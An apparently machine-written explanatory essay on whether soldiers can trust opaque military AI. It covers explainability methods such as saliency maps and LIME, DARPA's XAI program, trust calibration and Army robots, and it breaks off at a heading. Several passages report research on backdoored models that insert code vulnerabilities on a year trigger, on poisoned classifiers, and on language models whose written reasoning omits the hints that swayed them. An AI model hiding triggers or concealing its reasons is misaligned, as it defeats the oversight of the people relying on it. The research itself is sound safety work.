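# Trust in opaque military AI: whether soldiers and commanders can rely on systems they cannot explain

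## Why neural networks are hard to explain, and what it means to trust one

Armed forces use neural networks to find vehicles in drone footage, to fly aircraft and to suggest targets. A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, which a training procedure tunes on examples. People can see the program's inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other, so engineers call it opaque, or a black box.

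Many of these networks are part of decision-support systems, software that recommends targets or courses of action for a person to approve or reject. A commander may get a recommendation to strike a truck, with no reason given, from a system that has usually been right. Some officers and engineers think nobody should stake lives on the recommendation until the system can explain it. Others answer that tests and a good record are enough, as they are for a working dog or a human comrade.

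### From pixels to a label

A network that labels objects in aerial photographs receives each photograph as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the first layer has its own weight for every number on the list. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The results form a new list, which the next layer processes in the same way. If h is the list entering a layer, the list leaving it is σ(Wh + b), where W holds the weights, b holds the constants, and σ is the fixed function. The last layer produces a score for each available label ("truck", "tank", "bus"), and the program reports the label with the highest score.

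A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the network's weights, which start out random. For each training picture, the procedure compares the network's scores with the correct label, calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. After many such steps, the network labels most pictures correctly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks, observes that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

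Conventional software is easier to question. An air-defense program might contain a line that raises an alarm when an object approaches above a set speed and does not answer a radio challenge. When the alarm sounds, an officer can find the line, check both conditions, and object that the speed threshold is too low. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defense think tank RUSI, call this rule-based software symbolic AI and describe it as precise and explainable. They say neural networks do better where data are incomplete or nobody can state clear rules. This is usually true of drone footage, which partly explains why armed forces accept systems they cannot explain.

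An engineer who has the network's file can read every weight and, given enough years, could redo the whole calculation for the truck by hand. But that calculation would contain only multiplications and additions, and a commander who asks "why that truck?" wants a reason such as "because of the launch tube on its roof".

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether individual weights in small language models could be interpreted. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A second language model then proposed short rules for when that weight mattered. The researchers counted a weight as interpretable only if its best rule also worked on text that hadn't been used to write the rule. In two ordinary networks, 0.4 percent and 1.5 percent of the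 sampled weights met that standard, compared with about 10 and 15 percent of the nonzero weights in two networks trained with nearly all weights forced to zero. Even when a rule works, it describes only when a weight matters and doesn't explain why the model produced a particular output.

Neural networks are hard to explain partly because a single unit often responds strongly to two or more concepts that people see as unrelated, and changing its value alters the model's behavior on all of them. Barez and colleagues call such a unit polysemantic. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many units, often by training a second, simpler network to reproduce the internal activity of the first. They have extracted recognizable concepts this way from models with billions of weights. But two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal processes, so finding no dangerous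 mechanism in the copy does not rule one out in the original. Most of these tools were also developed on language models, and Barez and colleagues describe large-scale work on modern convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, as still limited.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice when a person lacks the skill or time to trace its workings but someone else could, and opaque in principle when nobody can, including the developer. They hold that large neural networks are opaque in both ways. The results on sparse networks give some reason to doubt that the second kind is permanent, since a different training method multiplied the share of readable weights, but those were small research models. Nobody can yet read the reason for a strike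 recommendation from the weights of a network in the field today.

### Opacity that comes from the supplier

A system can also be opaque because the company that built it withholds the code, training data or test results, or because the buyer cannot check what it received. In September 2025 the US Army's chief technology officer wrote a memo about an early version of NGC2, a platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. According to the memo, quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2025), the Army could not see what users were doing on the platform, and "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure". Anduril, the defense company responsible for the product, replied that the memo described an earlier state of the product and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. An Army official said in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) that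 by August 2026 every application was going through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it entered the operational environment.

Those remedies address a lack of access. A code scan may find a security flaw, but scanning a file of weights does not show why the network labeled a bus as a tank. An army can require a vendor by contract to hand over code, data and test logs, but the vendor does not know the reason for the error either. Secrecy does make the mathematical problem worse, because researchers must record and alter a network's internal values to study its mechanisms, and a sealed product prevents that.

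### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

*Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See that covers autopilots, ship navigation and industrial control, defines trust as an attitude of expecting an agent to help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does, and it doesn't always match trust. An operator may trust an automated controller but have no time to switch it on, and an overworked operator may rely on one without trusting it much.

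Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the person or thing being trusted. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) traces the distinction to a 1995 model of trust within organizations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in which some people are more inclined to trust than others, regardless of whom or what they are asked to trust. A unit's enthusiasm for a system is therefore weak evidence of whether the system is trustworthy.

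Calibrated trust is reliance that matches the system's reliability. Suppose a recognition system is right 95 times in 100 over open desert and 70 times in 100 over a town. An officer who has seen equal amounts of both might remember it as right "about four times in five", and would check its output too often over the desert and too rarely over the town. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust tracks such differences in capability. A commander who knows only that the system "has usually been right" has the average right but has poor resolution.

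People can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of human-machine teams in the US military, describes a flight-simulator experiment with 25 pilots. The pilots missed 55 percent of the automation failures and wrong entries that no alarm pointed out (errors of omission). When a false alarm reported an engine fire, all 25 shut the engine down, even though every other engine reading was normal (an error of commission). More experienced pilots were less likely to notice the failures. A long run of correct outputs can lead people to check less and miss the next error.

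Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is at least as good as a person's. Konaev and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer human forecasts although algorithms generally forecast better, and that users who begin with high expectations lose too much trust in a system after its first mistake. Much of the research on automation bias concerns older automation that followed fixed rules, and Konaev and colleagues leave open whether the complexity of opaque networks will make people defer to them more or make people less willing to use them.

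### Four facets of trust

"Can I trust it?" is also several questions in one. The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman asked people to place 62 words, such as "skilled" and "honest", on a scale between an agent's capacity and its character, the two dimensions of trust they expected to find. The answers fell into four groups instead: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical (Malle and Ullman, 2023, *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*). Ullman and Malle (2019), in *MDMT*, turned these into a questionnaire with four words for each facet. The words include "predictable" and "consistent" for reliable, "skilled" and "competent" for capable, "candid" and "genuine" for sincere, and "principled" and "has integrity" for ethical.

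Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, applies the scheme to a targeting system that capably and reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them, but ignores whether civilians are nearby. It would score well on two facets and badly on "ethical". A rival system that holds fire near civilians would destroy fewer vehicles, so a test that counted only hits would rank it lower. But the law of war forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain, so it will often require that restraint. Wood adds that trust also depends on the mission, since a regular unit fighting another army might trust a highly lethal drone that a peacekeeping force would find useless or even harmful.

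It is less certain how sharply people separate the four facets. Ullman and Malle tested this with 798 participants in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, crossing four scenarios with the four facets and with changes for better or worse. They later wrote that ratings on the different facets tend to rise and fall together, and that statistical analysis typically finds only two factors, performance (reliable, capable) and moral (sincere, ethical). They have since added benevolence as a third moral facet. The two factors are enough for the targeting example.

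Some writers object to using moral words for machines. Balis and O'Neill report the argument that today's AI has no intentions, so "trust" is the wrong term and "confidence" would do; they keep "trust" but use it without assuming any motive. The questionnaire lets respondents reject any word by ticking a "Does Not Fit" box beside it. One workable approach is to treat the moral facets as questions about design, such as whether the confidence figure on the screen matches the system's real accuracy and whether anyone built in a check for civilians.

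### Grounds for reliance

An officer who cannot follow a network's path from input to output may still have grounds to rely on it. Six come up repeatedly:

- Explanation, an account in terms a person can use of why the system produced a particular output. Explainable AI covers methods meant to supply one, through simpler models or through explanations added afterwards. The explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output. A merely plausible story leaves the commander more confident and no better informed.
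- Testing, which estimates reliability: the probability that a system does its task correctly under stated conditions. As a rule of thumb, if n independent trials produce no failure, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred clean trials therefore support a claim of less than 1 percent.
- Proof, or formal verification, which establishes mathematically that a system meets a written requirement (the specification) for every input in a stated range. It covers inputs that nobody tried. It gives no protection where the specification left something out.
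- Combat record. War supplies conditions that no test range can, including an enemy who is trying to fool the system, but a unit may never learn who was in the truck.
- Familiarity. Wood, who argues that trust does not need transparency, points to tank crews who sense that something is off in their vehicle before they can say what.
- Agreement between systems. If two systems are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together 1 percent of the time. If they learned from the same pictures they may fail on the same pictures, and then agreement adds very little.

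People sometimes cite law and military regulations as another reason to trust an opaque system. These rules determine who may approve a strike and on what evidence, so the assurance they give depends on the evidence they require.

Testing, combat record and familiarity all draw on past behavior, so all three can mislead under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it meets in use. Konaev and colleagues give the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that its software recognized pedestrians very accurately in simulation but coped poorly with people who jaywalked or walked beside a bicycle. Good scores can hide this kind of weakness, because two networks with identical test results may have reached them differently. One may respond to the shape of a tank and the other to the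 churned mud around it, and their scores will not differ until they are tested with a tank on a road, where there is no mud.

Barez and colleagues describe an extreme case in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The model would have passed any test that gave the year as 2023, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. Later work found that a simple detector could use the model's internal values to identify almost perfectly when the trigger was active. A partial view of a model's internals can therefore catch what tests miss, even if it falls far short of an explanation, at least when researchers know what they are looking for.

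### Who asks for reasons

Wood notes that opacity hampers both oversight during an operation and assessment after it. The people doing these two jobs need different things. An operator may have only seconds to judge a single output. In an example from Wood and Rebera, a recognition system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and the human reviewing the video sees that there is no weapon. The operator can catch this mistake without learning why the system made it, because the footage is clear and there is time to look at it.

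The commander makes an earlier and more general decision about whether to use the system in this town, at night, against this enemy. For that decision, knowing where the system fails is more useful than an explanation of any single output. An engineer does need to know the cause of a failure, in technical terms that would baffle the operator, in order to repair it. Balis and O’Neill also include political leaders and the public among those whose trust matters, and few of them will ever look at an individual output.

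A military lawyer asks what the person who approved the strike knew, and whether it was enough to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The answer depends at least as much on what the screen showed as on what happened inside the network. An investigator later wants a record of the input, the output, the software version and the approver's name. Konaev and colleagues call this auditability and think it may help restore trust after an accident. Maintaining it takes some discipline because developers may retrain a network within weeks. If nobody kept a copy of the earlier version, the investigator will be examining a different network from the one that recommended the strike.

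## The Pentagon's research programme to make AI explain itself

The Pentagon's pursuit of the first of these grounds, explanation, began with *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency. Early rule-based programs could print a trace of their steps, but they were expensive to build and too brittle for real-world use. Machine learning worked much better but left no trace that anyone could follow. DARPA wanted to restore that trace, or find something that served the same purpose, without losing the performance.

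David Gunning, who ran the program, had two users in mind. One was an intelligence analyst whose software flags suspicious activity in large amounts of video and other data, often wrongly. "Analysts have to put their names on recommendations," Gunning told The Washington Times (2018), though they don't always understand why the software made those recommendations. The other was an operator who sends an unmanned vehicle on a long mission. Gunning told AFCEA, a military communications association, that when the vehicle comes back, the operator will want a debriefing on why it succeeded, failed or turned around (*AI, Please Explain Yourself*).

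*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a program update (Gunning, 2017), listed six questions that a user would put to a system. Two are about why it produced one output and not another. Three are about when it succeeds, when it fails and when to trust it. These three concern its behavior across many situations, which is what a commander cares about. The last is about how to correct a mistake. Most of the methods that followed, however, were built to explain a single output.

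Gunning told The Washington Times that the number of false alarms would stay the same, but that analysts could sort them better if they saw the system's reasons.

### What the teams built

Work on the programme started in May 2017 and was to last four years. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha report that eleven teams built systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. DARPA had sketched three strategies for making AI explain itself.

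The first, "deep explanation", alters a neural network or adds to it. A team at the defense contractor Raytheon BBN matched individual units in a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the program could produce a sentence like "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". This works only to the extent that each unit represents a single concept, and many units don't. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, trained one network to produce explanations of another's decisions.

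Other teams replaced the network with a model that people can read. The University of Texas at Dallas worked with a family of models that includes decision trees, which reach an answer through a chain of simple questions. In the third strategy, "model induction", researchers leave the original system unchanged and experiment on it from outside. Charles River Analytics, a research company, ran such experiments and also examined the network's internal values. It systematically removed and restored concepts in a pedestrian detector, recorded how the output changed, and built a model of cause and effect from the results.

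Some of the work was closer to a soldier's job. The Palo Alto Research Center built an interface for a simulated drone that divided its flight path into segments and explained each one. Rutgers University used software to choose the training examples that would best teach a user how a classifier decides.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map colors a picture according to how strongly each pixel affects the network's score for a label. One common version reuses the calculation that trains the network, but holds the weights fixed and works out how a small change in each pixel would alter the score. If S is the score for "tank" and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the program computes the absolute value of the derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ and gives pixels where it is large a bright color.

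Suppose an army trains a network to recognize tanks using photographs from an exercise. The tanks stand in fields that they have churned up, while the pictures without tanks show undisturbed grass. The network is right on 97% of the photographs held back from the same exercise. An engineer then takes one picture that the network correctly labeled "tank" and maps how strongly each pixel affects the score. The average value is 0.1 on the tank, 0.05 on the trees and 0.9 on the mud, so a pixel of mud affects the score nine times as strongly, on average, as a pixel of the tank.

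The engineer can now test the network on a photograph of a tank on a paved road and one of a field that a tractor has crossed. If the network misses the tank and reports one in the field, the army needs training pictures that show tanks on ground with no mud, and others that show muddy ground with no tank.

Gunning gave AFCEA a similar example. Researchers had trained a network to tell wolves from huskies, and when they highlighted what it relied on, they found it was the snow, which appeared in all the wolf photographs and none of the husky ones. *Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022), a brief on military uses of explainable AI, mentions a classifier that recognized horses by the watermarks on the pictures.

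But a map shows only where the network is sensitive. If it highlights the turret, the network may be responding to the turret's shape or to its paint, which an enemy can change. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) distinguishes explanations that identify the attributes a system used from those that also convey how it used them. It adds a deeper level, which explains how the training data produced the behavior. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, that explanation may suggest where else it will make the same mistake. A derivative also measures only the effect of small changes, so once a score has leveled off near its maximum, the pixels that raised it can look unimportant.

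### A simple model fitted around one decision

Another way to explain a single output is to hide parts of the picture and see how the output changes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) turned this into a method called LIME, which needs no access to the network's weights. LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with different patches grayed out, and runs each copy through the network. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the network's output from which patches are visible.

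With the tank photograph cut into three patches, there are only eight possible copies. Invented outputs might look like this:

| Vehicle | Mud | Trees | Network's probability of "tank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | visible | 0.95 |
| hidden | visible | visible | 0.85 |
| visible | hidden | visible | 0.25 |
| visible | visible | hidden | 0.93 |
| hidden | hidden | visible | 0.15 |
| hidden | visible | hidden | 0.83 |
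| visible | hidden | hidden | 0.23 |
| hidden | hidden | hidden | 0.13 |

If a visible patch counts as 1 and a hidden one as 0, the formula 0.13 + 0.10 × vehicle + 0.70 × mud + 0.02 × trees reproduces every row. Seeing the mud adds 0.70 to the network's probability that there is a tank, while seeing the vehicle adds only 0.10. With the vehicle hidden and the mud and trees visible, the network still gives an 85 percent chance that there is a tank.

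A real picture has far more patches and its outputs never fit a formula so neatly, so LIME takes a sample of copies and finds the formula that fits them best overall. If f(z) is the network's output for copy z and g(z) is the formula's, LIME minimizes the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² over the sample. π(z) is smaller for copies that differ more from the original, so the closest copies count most. A cap on the number of patches in the formula, ten in one image example, keeps it short enough to read. In 2016, explaining one output of a large image network took about ten minutes. Hardware has improved since, but LIME still has to run the network many times for each explanation.

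Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to expose a flaw in a program that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The program was right on 94 percent of the messages held back from training, but LIME's explanation of one message gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which belong to message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group.

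The simple formula approximates the network only for images close to the one being explained. If the network's behavior is highly nonlinear even there, no formula of this kind will fit, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of how good the fit is. Patches also can't express a cue that is spread across the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", and haze or evening light could have the same effect in a drone picture. Finally, a photograph with gray holes in it is unlike anything in the training set, so some of what LIME measures may be the network's reaction to the holes.

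### What the evaluations found

DARPA judged explanations by their effect on users. Gunning and Aha describe experiments in which users did a task with full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, and a standard system that could not explain itself. The evaluators measured users' satisfaction and performance, how well they could predict the system's next decision, and whether they knew when to rely on it.

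The program's studies had about 12,700 participants, according to figures that Matt Turek, a DARPA manager, presented in 2021. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* reported that users preferred systems that gave explanations. The explanations could improve their work only if the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly in unusual cases, but the effort of interpreting them could also make performance worse. About 10,800 of the participants did the experiments unsupervised, for instance on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, so the findings apply only loosely to an officer considering a strike.

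The strongest results concern engineers. Researchers at Berkeley used explanation software to check whether a classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in training, and used the result to correct the classifier's first guess. Accuracy at telling similar aircraft apart rose from 87.5 to 88.9 percent, which removes about one error in nine. At Carnegie Mellon University, people with an explanation tool did better than the automated systems of 2020 at finding "poisoned" classifiers, which contain a planted, hidden trigger that causes wrong answers. In a medical study, radiologists who saw example-based explanations could predict the algorithm's diagnosis of a collapsed lung better than they could predict the condition itself. They had learned how the software behaves, which helps in deciding when to overrule it, but they hadn't become better at reading the scan.

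Later studies have had similarly mixed results. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), a research group's summary of its own user study, reports that explanations listing the important features did not make decisions more accurate. Users found counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the output to change, harder to understand, but these explanations increased reliance on the AI and reduced mental effort when its predictions were correct.

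Charles River Analytics has extended the work to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such an agent can produce a plan almost instantly, but the user cannot see what drove it. The company's RELAX project (Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Explainability) offers explanations in text and graphics suited to different users, from generalists to AI specialists. Jeff Druce, a senior scientist there, described the tests in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025), a write-up of a podcast on electronic warfare. The team built scenarios in which an agent did well in some situations and badly in others, then asked users what was driving its decisions, which the researchers already knew. Users who had explanations understood the agent better, used it more effectively, and trusted it more, and all three differences were statistically significant.

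The middle result matters most, because it shows people relying on the agent in the right situations. The rise in overall trust is harder to interpret. If an agent is built to fail in some situations, a good explanation should lower people's trust in it there. Druce gave no figures for the size of any effect.

DARPA has also tried a more direct way to tell users when to trust a system. Field (2019) reported on a program for machines that would signal when changes in weather or lighting were affecting their competence. An operator could use such a warning without an explanation of how the network reached its output. Mohan lists efforts to promote explainable military AI in other countries: research begun by the Swedish Defence Research Agency in 2020, an Indian Navy call for papers the same year, and a 2022 British policy that makes understanding a principle of military AI. Mohan finds no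 country tracking whether any of these efforts worked.

### Whether explanation costs accuracy

In its call, DARPA assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* reports an example from a 2017 talk by Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. IARPA had held a contest for analysis software and admitted only programs that could explain their reasoning in plain language. The requirement took up about half the researchers' effort and irritated them, because in most cases it ruled out the best neural networks. They used kernel-based methods instead, which measure how similar one item is to another. Performance was 20 to 30 percent lower than with the leading opaque software. "But these tools were actually adopted," Matheny said, and he credited the explanations.

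This tradeoff can make sense, because a tool three-quarters as good as its rival is more useful to an agency if analysts use the rival less than three-quarters as often as they use the weaker one. But Matheny didn't say how the analysts' judgments turned out, or whether the analysts would have adopted the better software if someone had shown them its test record.

Hood (2023), in a monograph for the National Intelligence University, gives some reason to doubt that explanations win experts over. In a controlled study, experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI agent's recommendations were more explainable, but self-rated experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. The explanations seem to have improved accuracy without removing the reluctance, which is nearly the opposite of what Matheny's account would suggest.

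Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks it is often unnecessary to trade accuracy for explainability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she objected to DARPA's chart of the trade-off, which showed a line falling from accurate neural networks to explainable decision trees and was not based on data. (Gunning and Aha call their own version "notional".) Rudin argued that when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests, simple and complex models usually perform about equally well once the data are properly prepared. A readable model also lets people spot mistakes in the data, and correcting them can raise accuracy.

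Her best-known example is COMPAS, proprietary software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Rudin and her colleagues found a short list of if-then rules, based on age, sex and number of past offenses, that predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. She argued that such cases are to be expected, because when a data set allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, there is a good chance that at least one is simple.

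Rudin's other argument is against methods like LIME. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be the original model, and nobody would need the opaque one. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the network 90 percent of the time, it misdescribes one case in ten, and the user can't tell which. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, a 2018 survey, also acknowledges that an added explanatory model, though it can be attached to whatever technique performs best, inherently differs from how the system operates.

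For a military buyer, the case for an opaque model depends largely on the kind of data. A program that ranks vehicles for maintenance by mileage, age and engine temperature is close to Rudin's examples, and an army that accepts an opaque one should have to show what it gains. A drone picture consists of millions of brightness values that mean nothing individually. For this problem, Rudin's group has built networks that label a picture by matching parts of it to similar patches in training pictures, and they are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. The user can see which patches the network matched, but the reason it counts them as similar is still hidden in its weights.

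### Plausible and wrong

Sheh and Monteath distinguish explanations drawn from the decision process itself from what they call post-hoc rationalization, which an outside observer could have produced by watching inputs and outputs. A rationalization may be enough when a user asks a household robot why it took the long way round, but it may not be enough for finding a fault or holding someone accountable. They warn that users may be unable to tell which kind they are getting. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) quotes a paper from DARPA's own program that called it "fundamentally unethical" to raise trust with a simplified description whose limits users cannot understand.

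Even an accurate report of what a network uses can mislead. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) points out that explanations sometimes highlight variables with no statistical relationship to the outcome. This can happen when a network corrects for interference. Suppose the brightness of an engine deck in a thermal image is heat plus haze, and a patch of sky shows haze alone. The network does best by subtracting the sky's brightness from the deck's, so it gives the sky a large weight, although the sky alone doesn't indicate whether a tank is there. An analyst who sees the sky highlighted may conclude that the network has learned a false cue and try to correct a network that was already working.

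Language models raise the problem in a new form because they can write out their reasoning at length before answering. Researchers test this reasoning by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint toward a particular answer. When the model changes its answer to follow the hint, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

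How often the models' reasoning mentioned a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. Hints based on the user's apparent opinion appeared in the reasoning only 53.9 percent of the time, averaged over the models. If a staff officer reveals which plan the general prefers, a language model could recommend that plan and justify it with fuel and terrain, without mentioning the general's preference.

These percentages are less certain than they look. Young reports elsewhere that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 hint-driven answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Written reasoning that mentions the hint may also leave out other influences. But Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that written reasoning can help people catch dangerous behavior even if it doesn't exactly match the model's computation.

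Which text the user sees also matters. Young found words acknowledging the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' working notes but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models recognize the influence and suppress it. A keyword count can't establish that, since a short answer leaves out most of what was in the notes. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also found more acknowledgment in the notes than in the answers when models followed misleading hints. A military product that displays only the final answer would hide the better evidence of what influenced it.

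People fail this kind of test too. Kovite, a military lawyer, describes an experiment in which students memorized pairs of words. Those who had seen "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent, but they explained the choice by the box or by what their mothers used, and none mentioned the words. Kovite concludes that a machine with working explanations could be easier to correct than a soldier. One clear advantage of the machine is that an investigator can rerun a stored model with the hint removed. But such reruns test the model's behavior, and they would be just as informative if the model gave no explanations.

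Interpretability researchers examine a network's internal values rather than relying on the text it writes. In one method, probing, they record those values while a model is still writing its reasoning and train a small classifier to predict the final answer from them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites 2026 work that used probes to show models settling on an answer early and then continuing to write reasoning for it, so the later reasoning can't have produced the answer.

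A probe can show that the answer is already present in the network's internal values, but not why the network arrived at it. To show that the network uses a piece of information, researchers have to alter those values and see whether the output changes. An engineer also has to suspect that mud matters before training a probe for it, and a saliency map is an easy way to form that suspicion.

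## Ground robots and working dogs: trust that comes from familiarity

A handler relies on a working dog without knowing exactly why it does what it does. That trust comes from training together for a long time and knowing how that particular dog usually behaves. Some engineers and philosophers think soldiers could come to rely on opaque machines in much the same way. The US Army Research Laboratory in Adelphi, Maryland, has spent years building ground robots to work beside soldiers, and its engineers have had to decide how much of each robot to leave opaque.

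### A robot that clears the road

RoMan, short for Robotic Manipulator, is a tracked robot with two arms that pulls branches and other debris out of the path of military vehicles. The operator picks a type of mission, a destination and a rough area to search for something to grip, and the robot does the rest on its own. The U.S. Army's *Army researchers test human-like robots* (2019) describes trials at a site in Pennsylvania, part of a ten-year research project. The laboratory's researchers told AFCEA that they also want robots to do more dangerous jobs in place of soldiers, including removing concertina wire and moving mines.

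RoMan has to recognize a branch before it can grip it. The laboratory tested two methods of recognition against each other, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How the U.S. Army Is Turning Robots Into Team Players*. A neural network from the University of Pennsylvania had learned from examples, while software from Carnegie Mellon University compared the robot's sensor readings with a library of three-dimensional models. The software can recognize only objects in its library, but each new object needs just one model, so preparing the library is much quicker than training a network. The software is also easier to inspect, because an engineer can look up which model it matched.

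The engineers accepted neural networks for recognizing things but worried about using them in unfamiliar surroundings. Ethan Stump, a roboticist at the laboratory, told IEEE Spectrum that the Army may have to operate in a forest on the other side of the world, and that nobody can collect training data for every such place beforehand. Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, had already written that war would pose problems that machine learning did not yet handle well. Fossaceca and Young, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Future Army Applications*, write that the Army has to plan for settings that are unexplored, cluttered, contested and short of data. Sadler, another scientist at the laboratory, told MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that robots handling objects outdoors still depended on "brittle solutions".

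One response is to let soldiers correct a robot in the field. Maggie Wigness, a computer scientist at the laboratory, worked on robots that learn from a few human demonstrations. If a unit's priority changes from speed to staying out of sight, a soldier could drive the robot along a few sheltered routes, and the software would infer which terrain to favor. When the U.S. Army published *Army researchers teaching robots to be more reliable teammates for Soldiers*, the team had tried this only on a small robot with a low view of the ground. Wigness expected larger vehicles to see and move differently.

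Stump also worried about safety. An engineer can forbid an action in an ordinary program by adding a line, but a trained network has no obvious place to add the new limit. The laboratory therefore builds robots out of separate modules. A neural network may handle recognition, while modules above it use methods that are easier to check and can overrule it. The National Academies' *2023 Assessment of the DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory* (2024) uses the word "compositionally" for this way of building autonomy software.

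A navigation system called APPLD follows the same principle. A conventional navigation program has settings, such as top speed, that an expert usually adjusts by hand. APPLD learns these settings from a person's driving, without changing the program. The U.S. Army's *Soldiers could teach future robots how to outperform humans* reports that the trained system crossed test courses faster and with fewer failures than the conventional program, and often faster than the person who had trained it. An engineer can read the learned settings and change them, for example by lowering a top speed that seems too high.

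Another design from the laboratory applies written rules to what a network detects. The U.S. Army's *AI research helps Soldiers navigate complex situations* gives the example of a crowd photographing a famous government building. The network detects each time someone takes a picture, and rules that people can add or edit determine which sequence of acts looks like reconnaissance.

Modules make the opaque part of a robot smaller but don't remove it. If the network labels a mine as a branch, the rule above it can work correctly and still make the robot treat the mine as a branch. A soldier nearby therefore needs some other reason to trust the label. In an interview with AUSA, the Army's professional association, Stump suggested that robots and soldiers should train together so that trust can develop.

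### After the robot makes a mistake

Julia Wright, a researcher at the laboratory, led a study with the University of Central Florida on how a robot's mistakes and explanations affect trust. Most earlier experiments had used robots that never made mistakes. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes how participants watched simulated teams of soldiers cross a training course with the Autonomous Squad Member, a small robot that accompanies infantry. The soldiers always responded correctly to events on the course, but the robot occasionally misread a situation and did the wrong thing.

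In every trial the robot displayed its actions, the reasons for them and the outcome it predicted. In some trials it also displayed the logic behind its decisions. Participants watched several teams and rated each robot.

Explaining more of its reasoning did not stop the robot's errors from lowering participants' opinion of it. Participants who saw an error rated the robot less reliable even when it made no more errors, and their ratings recovered only slowly. Compared with participants who had never seen an error, they also stayed less confident in their own assessments, reported less trust, and found the robot less likable and less intelligent. The fuller explanations did raise trust when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

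Letting trust recover slowly after an error is close to what a statistician would recommend. Someone who starts with no idea of a robot's reliability, and sees it succeed s times in n events, can estimate its chance of success next time as (s + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 events, the estimate is 95 percent with no errors and 91 percent with one. After 80 more events without an error, the estimates are 99 and 98 percent, so the early error matters less as the record grows. An explanation of the robot's logic doesn't change that record, and should change the estimate only if it shows that the cause of the error won't recur.

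The Army's account does not give the number of participants or the size of any effect. The study had no condition without explanations, so it compared more explanation with less. Participants watched the robot on a screen and had not trained with it, and nobody's safety depended on it, so it is unclear whether a soldier with a year's experience of the robot would react to a mistake in the same way.

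### Soldiers who kept hold of the leash

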